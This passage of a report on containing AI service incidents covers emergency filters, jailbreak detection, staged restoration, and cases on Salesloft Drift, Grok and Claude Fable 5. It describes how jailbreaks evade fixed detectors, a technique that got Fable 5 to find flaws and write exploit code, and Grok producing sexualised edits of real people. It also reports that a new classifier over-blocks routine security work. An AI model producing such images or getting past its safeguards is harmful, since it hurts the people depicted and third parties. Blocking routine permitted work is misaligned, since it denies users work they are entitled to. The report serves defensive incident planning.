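People don't share the model's faults, but they are much slower. If a clerk needs six minutes per complaint, the shop would need 200 clerks to replace the assistant. Twenty clerks can handle 200 complaints an hour, and the other 1,800 have to wait. After eight hours the backlog is 14,400 complaints, which would take the same clerks 72 hours to clear even if no new ones arrived.

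The shop should therefore decide in advance which complaints go to people first, such as those from customers whose medicine hasn't arrived, and use a form to collect the details of the rest. The clerks also need a way to issue refunds that doesn't depend on the assistant or its credentials, and enough practice to use it on a busy day.

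## Checking that the restriction holds, tightening it and lifting it

A restriction that works at first may fail within hours because attackers reword their requests or find a route that staff left open. It can also keep blocking customers long after the attack has ended. Staff need to keep measuring the restriction's effects to notice either problem.

### What to measure

The most important number is the share of harm that the restriction still stops. To measure it, staff have to look for attacks that succeeded, because the filter's log records only what the filter blocked. The online shop, for example, can compare each refund with the order and delivery records. If the filter blocked 264 fraudulent requests in an hour and the check finds another 36 that got through, the filter stopped 88% of the 300 requests. If those 36 refunds were larger on average than the ones it blocked, it stopped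 less than 88% of the loss.

Recent hours usually look better than they were because some wrong refunds take time to find. Suppose the check finds only half of them within six hours because some delivery records arrive later. The real number is then 72 instead of 36, and the filter stopped 79%. Staff can measure this delay using older refunds and correct the latest figures for it.

Other signs appear sooner but are ambiguous.

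| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks fewer requests | The attackers gave up | They found a wording it misses | Look for harm among the requests it let through |
| More messages score just below the threshold | Customers are asking about something new | Attackers are testing variants | Read a sample |
| Traffic grows on another route, such as the mobile app | Ordinary growth | The attackers moved there | Compare with the same hour in earlier weeks, and send a known attack through that route |
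| More blocked users complain | More people know where to complain | The filter blocks a new kind of legitimate request | Replay the blocked requests |

Microsoft recommends monitoring for unusual outputs, shifts in classifier confidence and sudden rises in user reports. CoSAI adds token use and response time, since a jump in either can indicate scraping or an attempt to exhaust the service. Staff should record normal values before an incident so that they have a basis for comparison.

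### How quickly a fixed filter loses accuracy

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures what happens to a jailbreak detector that nobody updates. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. In the last month, with both detectors set to wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests, the one left unchanged caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the one retrained every week caught 99.7%. On a service that receives 1,000 jailbreaks a day, the unchanged detector would miss 55 a day and the retrained one would miss three.

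The retrained detector needed no new human labels. Each week it classified the new messages, and the researchers then trained it on its own answers as if they were correct. Over the whole period this worked as well as having people label everything. Most new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly.

An emergency filter is in a weaker position because it starts with far fewer examples. In one test, the detector had only one week of labelled data and was allowed to wrongly block 0.3% of harmless requests. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on its own labels, 95.6% when retrained monthly and 95.5% without retraining. With human labels it caught 99.8%. A team that starts from a few dozen examples should therefore have people label new messages, at least for the first weeks.

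Self-labelling also fails on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system, called active monitoring. It starts from a request that has already produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the jailbreak's wording from the harmful question inside it, and the software replaces that question with ten other harmful ones. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the wording as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the harmful GCG attacks.

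Active monitoring is better for finding new variants than for blocking them, because it acts after the model has answered and wrongly flags about 1% of harmless requests. On a service with a million requests a day, that could mean 10,000 false alerts. Staff could run it on a sample, review the strongest results by hand, and add the confirmed attacks to the filter's training data.

The study probably understates how quickly an emergency filter becomes less effective. Much of the dataset comes from a simulation that draws ten jailbreaks a day from a pool of 76, weighted by votes on a website, so many wordings appear repeatedly. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or write jailbreaks to evade it. Attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the specific filter.

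### A deadline for a declining filter

Staff can turn an estimate of the decline into a deadline. Suppose an emergency filter first stops 95% of the harm and its effect then falls exponentially, so that after *t* hours it stops

*e*(*t*) = 0.95 × e^(−*t*/24).

Under the break-even formula, a filter facing $50,000 of harm an hour must stop at least 64% of it to be cheaper than shutdown. The filter reaches that level when

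*t* = 24 × ln(0.95/0.64) ≈ 9.5 hours.

After that, each further hour with the filter costs more than an hour of shutdown, unless staff have improved the filter in the meantime.

The 24 in the formula is an assumption, and staff have to estimate its value from their own incident. If the filter is stopping 80% of the harm after six hours, the value is 6/ln(0.95/0.80), or about 35, and the deadline moves to almost 14 hours. The table shows how the deadline changes with this value. The last column uses the 91% that a filter must stop when the harm is $200,000 an hour.

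| Decay constant | Deadline at 64% | Deadline at 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4.7 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 9.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 72 hours | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 168 hours | 66 hours | 7 hours |

If the fixed detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* had followed the same kind of curve, it would have taken about six years to fall to 64%. Such slow decay isn't a safe assumption during an attack, but the comparison shows that the decay rate depends mostly on how hard people try to get past the filter.

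Updating the filter extends the deadline. If staff restore it to 95% every eight hours, its effectiveness never falls below 68%. A full retraining like Sangfor's takes 16 hours, and by then the filter would stop only 49%, so staff would have to add phrases or revise the judge's policy in the meantime. Peng and colleagues likewise write that the value of rapid response depends on finding and answering new jailbreaks before attackers can exploit them.

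A real decline may also be sudden. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers held for the first five days of public attacks and failed during the last two. If someone posts a working bypass on a forum, a filter's effect could drop from 90% to 30% in an hour, and a curve fitted to the earlier hours would not predict the drop. The deadline is therefore the latest time for a decision, and staff need other triggers for deciding sooner.

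### The Salesloft Drift breach

Sometimes the filter or block works as intended, but the attacker has another way in. The software company Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password, to copy the customer records that Drift's users kept in Salesforce. The attacker took data from hundreds of Salesforce customers' systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). The chatbot's model wasn't at fault, so a restriction on the model alone would have been too narrow to stop the theft.

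Salesloft recorded its response in notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe what Google's investigators found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The news site Salesforce Ben gives the date the shutdown was announced.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | The attacker copies data from Salesforce |
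| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google reports that the attacker also used tokens for Drift Email, and disconnects Drift from Google Workspace |
| 2 September | Salesloft announces that it will take Drift offline |
| 5 September | Drift goes offline |
| 16 September | Drift's core functions return |

Salesloft's first notices wrongly told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident hadn't affected them. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the attacker's access through Drift Email had exposed one employee email account.

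The investigators later found that the attacker had entered Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, and then Drift's cloud servers, which held tokens for customers' connections to many other products. Revoking the Salesforce tokens had therefore blocked only one use of the stolen material.

The narrow restriction may not have led to any further theft. The only email access that Larsen and colleagues date was on 9 August, before any restriction. However, the email tokens apparently stayed valid for eight days after the first restriction, and the attacker could have used them. On 20 August, staff needed to ask where the attacker had obtained the Salesforce tokens. Until they knew, it was safer to assume that the attacker had every token stored in the same place. Revoking all of them would have forced customers to reconnect their products, but this would have been much less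 disruptive than the 11 days without Drift that followed.

Salesforce, by contrast, also disconnected Salesloft's main product, which is separate from Drift. Customers could still send emails and make calls with it, but their records stopped updating and their sales forecasts became unavailable. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired, found only limited reconnaissance by the attacker in the main product. The precaution was reasonable while nobody knew how far the attacker had got, and Salesforce could reverse it once Mandiant had checked.

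### Grok's image editing

xAI offers its chatbot Grok in several places, including the social network X, a website and an app. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

On 9 January, Grok began telling most X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without one. TechSpot reports that even on X, the limit applied only to free users who asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on the desktop site, or by holding a finger on an image in the X app.

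*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the wider limits X announced on 14 January as an attempt to stop Grok undressing images of real people. The Grok account on X would no longer make such edits, and X would block all its users from generating these images in places where they are illegal.

Outside tests found a large improvement on X and much less elsewhere. The research group AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok posted on X around the new year, and about half showed people in minimal clothing. The group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. The fall began before the second announcement, so the first limit or an unannounced change must explain at least part of it. Grok's website and app still produced far more explicit images, including full nudity.

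Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports a test by nine of its journalists, who submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other to the chatbot. They told it that the people in the photos hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

- In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%).
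- In late January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%).
- ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the same or nearly the same requests.

The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, since a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Both figures are far too high for a working restriction.

Anyone who measured only Grok's public posts would have concluded that the limits worked. But users could edit photographs in the same way through several routes, and each limit closed only some of them. Restricting the image model itself would have covered every route but also blocked more harmless editing. The alternative is to list every route. X doesn't seem to have assessed Grok, since Vergnolle finds no mention of it as a risk in the three annual reports that EU law required from the platform. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had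 not decided the case by early December.

### When to escalate to shutdown

Staff make better decisions about shutdown if they agree on the triggers when they apply the restriction, before they have put a day's work into saving it. Five triggers follow from the break-even calculation and the two cases:

1. The share of harm that the restriction stops is about to fall below the break-even level.
2. Harm appears on a route that staff hadn't listed, and they can't close it within the hour.
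3. Staff confirm a single case of severe, irreversible harm that the restriction should have prevented.
4. Monitoring fails, so nobody can tell whether the restriction still works.
5. The deadline arrives without an update that has passed its tests.

The first trigger has to allow for the time a shutdown takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply this idea to dangerous misuse of an AI assistant. Their hypothetical developer keeps paying testers to look for holes in its safeguards after release, and forecasts the risk a month ahead because it might need a month to correct a problem. If necessary, it restricts access before the forecast exceeds a fixed limit. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

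The same reasoning applies during an incident, but over hours. Suppose measuring the filter's effect takes two hours and shutting the service down takes one. With a decay constant of 24 hours, the filter loses about 12% of its remaining effect in those three hours. To finish the shutdown by the time the effect falls to 64%, staff must start this process when it falls to 73%, about 6.5 hours after they switched the filter on.

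Small numbers can trigger a false alarm. If the filter really stops 80% of attacks and there are 40 attacks an hour, the measured hourly rate will fall below 73% about one hour in six by chance. With two hours of data, the chance drops to about one in 15. A company might accept that risk if its shutdown lasts an hour, but before shutting down a service that hospitals use, staff should check a second sign, such as whether known attacks now get through.

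Staff can also escalate without shutting down the whole service. If the second trigger fires because attackers have moved to the mobile app, staff can take the app offline and leave the website running. That makes sense once or twice. If attackers appear on a fourth route after staff close a third, staff evidently don't know all the routes and should take the service down while they list them.

### Testing before the restriction comes off

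A week without incidents isn't enough reason to lift a restriction, because the restriction may be what prevented them. Staff need evidence that the service would be safe without it. For a known fault, that means repairing it and testing the repair. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, running penetration tests and holding exercises in which a team plays the attacker. The tests have to run on an isolated copy of the service with the emergency filter switched off.

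If investigators never find a single cause, staff can lift the restriction once a permanent control blocks the same path. For the shop, that could be a payment system that rejects any refund larger than the original price. The assistant might still follow hidden instructions, but it could no longer overpay.

The number of attempts limits what staff can conclude when no attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 attempts, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so if none succeeds, staff can be 95% confident that the success rate is below roughly 0.1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts with no success. If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

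Even 0.1% may be too high if a single success could be disastrous, since an attacker can try thousands of times.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks, and adaptive attackers break both conditions. Suppose testers try 30 wordings 100 times each and none works. They have 3,000 results, but they can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of new wordings of the same kind would work. Testing 3,000 different wordings is much better, but if one wording in 10,000 works, the testers still have a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who learns from each failure may find it sooner than random testing would, and anyone who copies it from a forum can then succeed on nearly every try.

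Staff should therefore add tests by skilled people who know about the repair and have time to work around it. Clymer and colleagues measure how many hours each tester spends and how many harmful requests the tester gets the model to fulfil. They want testers who are more competent on average than the expected attackers, with comparable resources and good incentives to succeed. If five experts find nothing in 200 hours, that is better evidence about a determined attacker than another 3,000 automatic tests, though it doesn't give a success rate.

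The last set of tests should use legitimate requests. A repair that makes the assistant refuse every refund would pass all the attack tests.

### Returning in stages

Tests miss some problems, so a staged return exposes only part of the service at first. CoSAI recommends phased restoration, with approval from the company's leaders at key points and closer monitoring throughout. Microsoft calls for a watch period after each stage of the response, with explicit conditions for ending it.

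The length of a watch period should depend on how many cases staff need to see. Suppose the shop wants to restore its disabled refund tool. The assistant normally pays 300 refunds an hour. Clerks will check each automatic refund afterwards, and the shop wants 3,000 correct ones at each stage to be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong. Each stage also lasts at least a day, because traffic differs between day and night.

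| Refunds the assistant pays by itself | Refunds an hour | Time to reach 3,000 | Watch period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 50% | 150 | 20 hours | 24 hours |
| All | 300 | 10 hours | 24 hours |

The return takes just over six days. Each refund takes two minutes to check, so the clerks need at least 100 hours at each stage. The shop may therefore prefer to check a sample and accept a looser limit. If the clerks find a wrong refund that matches the original fault, the shop goes back to the previous stage and investigates.

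This schedule works for a malfunction, which appears at a steady rate. After an attack, the shop should watch for longer, because the attackers may have stopped trying and could return when they hear that refunds are automatic again. It helps to keep the old filter running without blocking during this time, so that staff can see whether familiar attacks reappear and turn blocking back on at once.

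Staff should also lift restrictions one at a time. If the shop reconnects the courier's mailbox and restores the refund tool on the same day, and a wrong refund follows, staff won't know which change to undo. They could start with the restriction that inconveniences customers most relative to the protection it gives.

Salesloft restored Drift in roughly this way. It first replaced customers' and employees' credentials, improved its logs and reduced access rights. Chat and reporting returned on 16 September, and connections to other companies' products followed one after another. By then Mandiant had established how the attacker got in, although its investigation didn't end until 30 September. Anthropic also brought Claude Fable 5 back in stages in mid-2026.

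After two systems are reconnected, their data may need to be reconciled before normal updates can resume. While Salesforce had Salesloft's main product disconnected, each system continued to change its own copy of the data. CyberScoop reports that the connection returned on the Sunday after Drift went offline, but Salesloft's staff had to reconcile the data with each customer before restarting the automatic updates. Salesloft also warned Drift's customers to ignore any notifications they received from tests that weekend. Without such a warning, customers could mistake a test for a second attack.

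### Expiry dates

A restriction can last for years if nobody lifts it. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes rules that staff added to the company's code-hosting site during past attacks to block suspicious traffic. The rules stayed in place after the attacks ended, and people who had opened only a few pages began getting "too many requests" errors.

GitHub's rules wrongly blocked three or four requests in every 100,000. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 30 to 40, too few to stand out in the overall figures. GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Engineers had to trace the blocked requests through several layers of software to find which rule was responsible, because each layer kept its logs in a different format. GitHub compared what each rule was blocking with what its creators had meant it to block, and removed the rules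 that no longer served their purpose.

These rules dealt with ordinary web traffic, but an emergency AI filter can also outlast its incident. A leftover AI filter is even harder to notice, because a customer who gets a refusal may assume that the model normally refuses such requests.

GitHub did not consistently set expiry dates on emergency rules in the past. It now treats them as temporary by default, and making one permanent should take a deliberate, documented decision. A company can do the same by recording five things when it applies a restriction: what it should block, who owns it, when it expires, which test would justify lifting it, and how to identify the requests it blocks. If the internal log includes a rule number for every refusal, an engineer can trace a complaint to the rule behind it in minutes.

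The company must also decide what happens on the expiry date. If the filter switches off at midnight, an attacker who is still trying will get through while most of the staff are asleep. If it stays on until someone acts, it may stay on indefinitely. A low-risk rule, such as a cap on requests, can switch automatically to only logging matches. A filter against severe harm should stay on past the date, and the software should alert the filter's owner a day before, then the owner's manager if nobody responds.

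Renewing a filter should take some effort. The company could require the filter's owner to show that it stopped a real attack in the past two weeks, or that the fault behind it still exists, and to report how many legitimate requests it blocked. A filter that hasn't matched an attack for a month may still be worth keeping if the attackers would return once it was removed. In that case, the company should openly make it permanent, with a proper threshold, tests on current traffic and someone to maintain it.

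## A full withdrawal and a filtered return: Claude Fable 5, June to July 2026

Anthropic took its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for all users on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, to comply with a US government order. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier for cybersecurity requests. The case covers most stages of containment, from the first report of a fault to the gradual loosening of the filter, although Anthropic didn't freely make the most important decision, to withdraw the models.

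Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers send risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Much of the detail about 11 and 12 June comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), which both rely partly on unnamed sources. All times are in Washington local time.

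| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | A Commerce Department letter bars foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic gets a licence |
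| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was.

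Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. If these findings are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of this particular harm, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online.

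But that comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials also had to consider whether the technique would reveal stronger abilities on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no tests on harder targets.

The government gave little explanation for the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for why they were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the same letter noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic also complained that it had received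 no specific details.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

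It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the company to pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking added that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But Herrera and Nolan's source on Anthropic's side said the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable 5 as a security threat. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model before its release and approved it.

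Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a widely used model. It expects every model to have some jailbreaks, so a recall for each one would halt new releases across the industry. This is a good argument against automatically recalling a model after any jailbreak, but whether this jailbreak was serious depends on what it gives an attacker beyond existing tools.

Most outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter's judgement that models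 of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

That judgement conflicts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. An official believed Anthropic had reason to take any hole in Fable 5's safeguards seriously. Public support for the order came mainly from the administration. David Sacks, an administration adviser, called the issue serious but said Anthropic should be able to resolve it easily. Axios also reports that at least five companies besides Amazon had called officials, but it does not name the companies.

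Lawyers questioned the order on other grounds. Export rules traditionally cover sending goods, software or technical information to someone, whereas customers send prompts to a model on Anthropic's servers. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether answering such a prompt is an export. Anthropic couldn't wait for a court to decide because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

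After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, developed with its Glasswing partners. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's technique would probably get that rating if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Such a scale could have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, but only if someone other than the developer could check the scores.

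### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been available for only about three and a half days, so few products can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and most customers could return to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on a broad index of model performance from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Opus 4.8 ranked second, so it was a strong fallback for ordinary work.

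The average probably understates the loss on long tasks. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead grows as tasks get longer and more complex. In one early test, the payments company Stripe used it for a day to change code throughout a 50-million-line codebase, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A customer halfway through such a project would have had to wait or accept a weaker model.

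The fallback made less difference to Fable 5's users in cybersecurity, because the classifiers already sent most of those requests to Opus 4.8. The partners with access to Mythos 5 lost more. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the open letter as saying that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". The partners may have kept Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic considered comparable or somewhat weaker in most cases. Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as covering the company's "Mythos and Fable models", which could include Preview.

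Because of the withdrawal, subscribers also lost the last ten days of a 14-day introductory offer. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June. After the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits through 7 July.

### Whether a narrower restriction was possible

Before the letter arrived, Anthropic could have restricted requests instead of users. Amazon's technique resembled an ordinary request to review code, so a list of forbidden phrases would have been nearly useless. But Anthropic could adjust how strict its classifiers were, and its software for rerouting requests to Opus 4.8 was already running. It could have temporarily sent every request to find flaws in code to Opus 4.8, then tried Amazon's technique again to check that Fable 5 no longer answered.

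That would probably have taken hours rather than weeks. It would have slowed down some programmers, but Opus 4.8 could do the work in Amazon's report anyway. This was a better choice than leaving Fable 5 unchanged or withdrawing it, because the path was known, no damage had been reported and there was a good fallback. It is uncertain whether it would have satisfied the government. One source said a fix would have been enough, but Herrera and Nolan relay press accounts that officials later insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently provide.

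The case for a voluntary pause was stronger than Anthropic's statement suggests. Pausing for a day or two would have done little harm so soon after launch, and the company could have used the time to test the technique on harder targets. Anthropic has since said it is creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

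After 5.21 p.m., even a perfect filter would have left Anthropic in breach, because the order restricted who could use the model, regardless of what they asked. To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every user, including people inside the United States and its own staff. Business customers would have had to do the same for the people who used their products.

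Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and identity checks on that scale can't be set up in an evening. If only a million users needed the model urgently and a person took five minutes to check each passport, 500 reviewers on eight-hour shifts would need about 21 working days, longer than the model was offline. Automated checks would be faster, but a company needs to have them ready beforehand. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, similarly advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality.

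Mythos 5 was easier to restrict because it had few users, all in known organisations. Some US partners could presumably have confirmed within a few days which of their staff were American. Anthropic would also have needed enough American engineers to run the service without their foreign colleagues. Under threat of prosecution, it was reasonable to shut everything down first and look for exceptions afterwards.

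The order therefore forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and because the company had no nationality checks, everyone else lost access too. Anthropic chose to keep the older models online. Without the order, it would probably have kept Fable 5 running as well, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that an operator with all the facts considered shutdown the best response.

### The limited return of Mythos 5

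Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to listed organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to it. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

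*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the first recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, was still under discussion with the government on 30 June, although the legal controls had ended.

An allowlist suited Mythos 5 because the government had said it was worried that the wrong people might use the model. The department also included foreign employees, so nobody had to check the nationality of each person at a listed organisation, which had been the hardest part of the original order. But a provider that shares control of an allowlist with a government should agree beforehand on who can add a name. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials had approved 111 more organisations for the earlier Mythos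 model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 was released.

### What the new classifier blocks

The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

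Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
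| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Anthropic says the requests in Amazon's report belong in the third category, which means it built a filter against what it considered routine defensive work. It might not have chosen this filter if it hadn't been negotiating with the government at the time.

The new classifier also affects the last category, since it flags more routine coding and debugging. The problem already existed at launch. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensics work during early tests. Anthropic didn't publish the classifier's false-positive rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many legitimate requests it blocks for each attack it stops.

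Security teams lose the most on difficult vulnerabilities that only the stronger model would have found, which are also the ones Anthropic most wants to keep from attackers.

### The evidence for the return

The 99% figure is good evidence that the filter blocks the reported technique, but it doesn't show how the filter handles new wordings. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied them. In the Rapid Response experiment, the best defence did worse on variants it hadn't seen, and Fable 5's new filter may well have the same weakness.

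Fable 5's older safeguards had more testing behind them. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports bringing the model back, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June and safe enough on 30 June.

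Promises about future cooperation may have mattered as much as the filter. Lutnick's 26 June letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks and computing power for their research. When Lutnick lifted the controls, the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not specify what had changed.

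Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own products and later on other companies' cloud platforms. This spread out the technical work but didn't test the filter in stages, because users worldwide regained access on the first day. Anthropic did open a programme on HackerOne for outsiders to report new jailbreaks.

Nobody can tell from this case whether a filter would have contained the problem in June, because customers had no filtered version of Fable 5 during the 18 days of controls. There are no figures from that period for attacks stopped, legitimate requests blocked or attempts to get round the filter. Nobody can infer from the length of the outage how long such a filter takes to build either, because Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready and negotiations may have caused much of the delay.

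### Later results

Most of the later evidence is about wrongful blocks rather than missed attacks. In September, Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% for some users, but the company had already lost some goodwill over the filter. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

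Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in Anthropic's early tests. If both reductions applied to the same traffic, about 16% of the original blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). The true figure may be quite different, because the September estimate counted interventions per session for some users, while the November estimate covered several products.

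Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If Fable 5.1's safeguards are also as robust as Fable 5's, most of the blocking in July did little for security. But these are the company's own figures, and blocks can also fall because a filter misses more attacks. In a convincing test, outside experts would attack the July and November versions with the same methods for the same amount of time.

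In November, Fable still sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so the filter had become a lasting part of the product. Organisations that need the blocked functions can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, which Anthropic expanded in October. Business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes.
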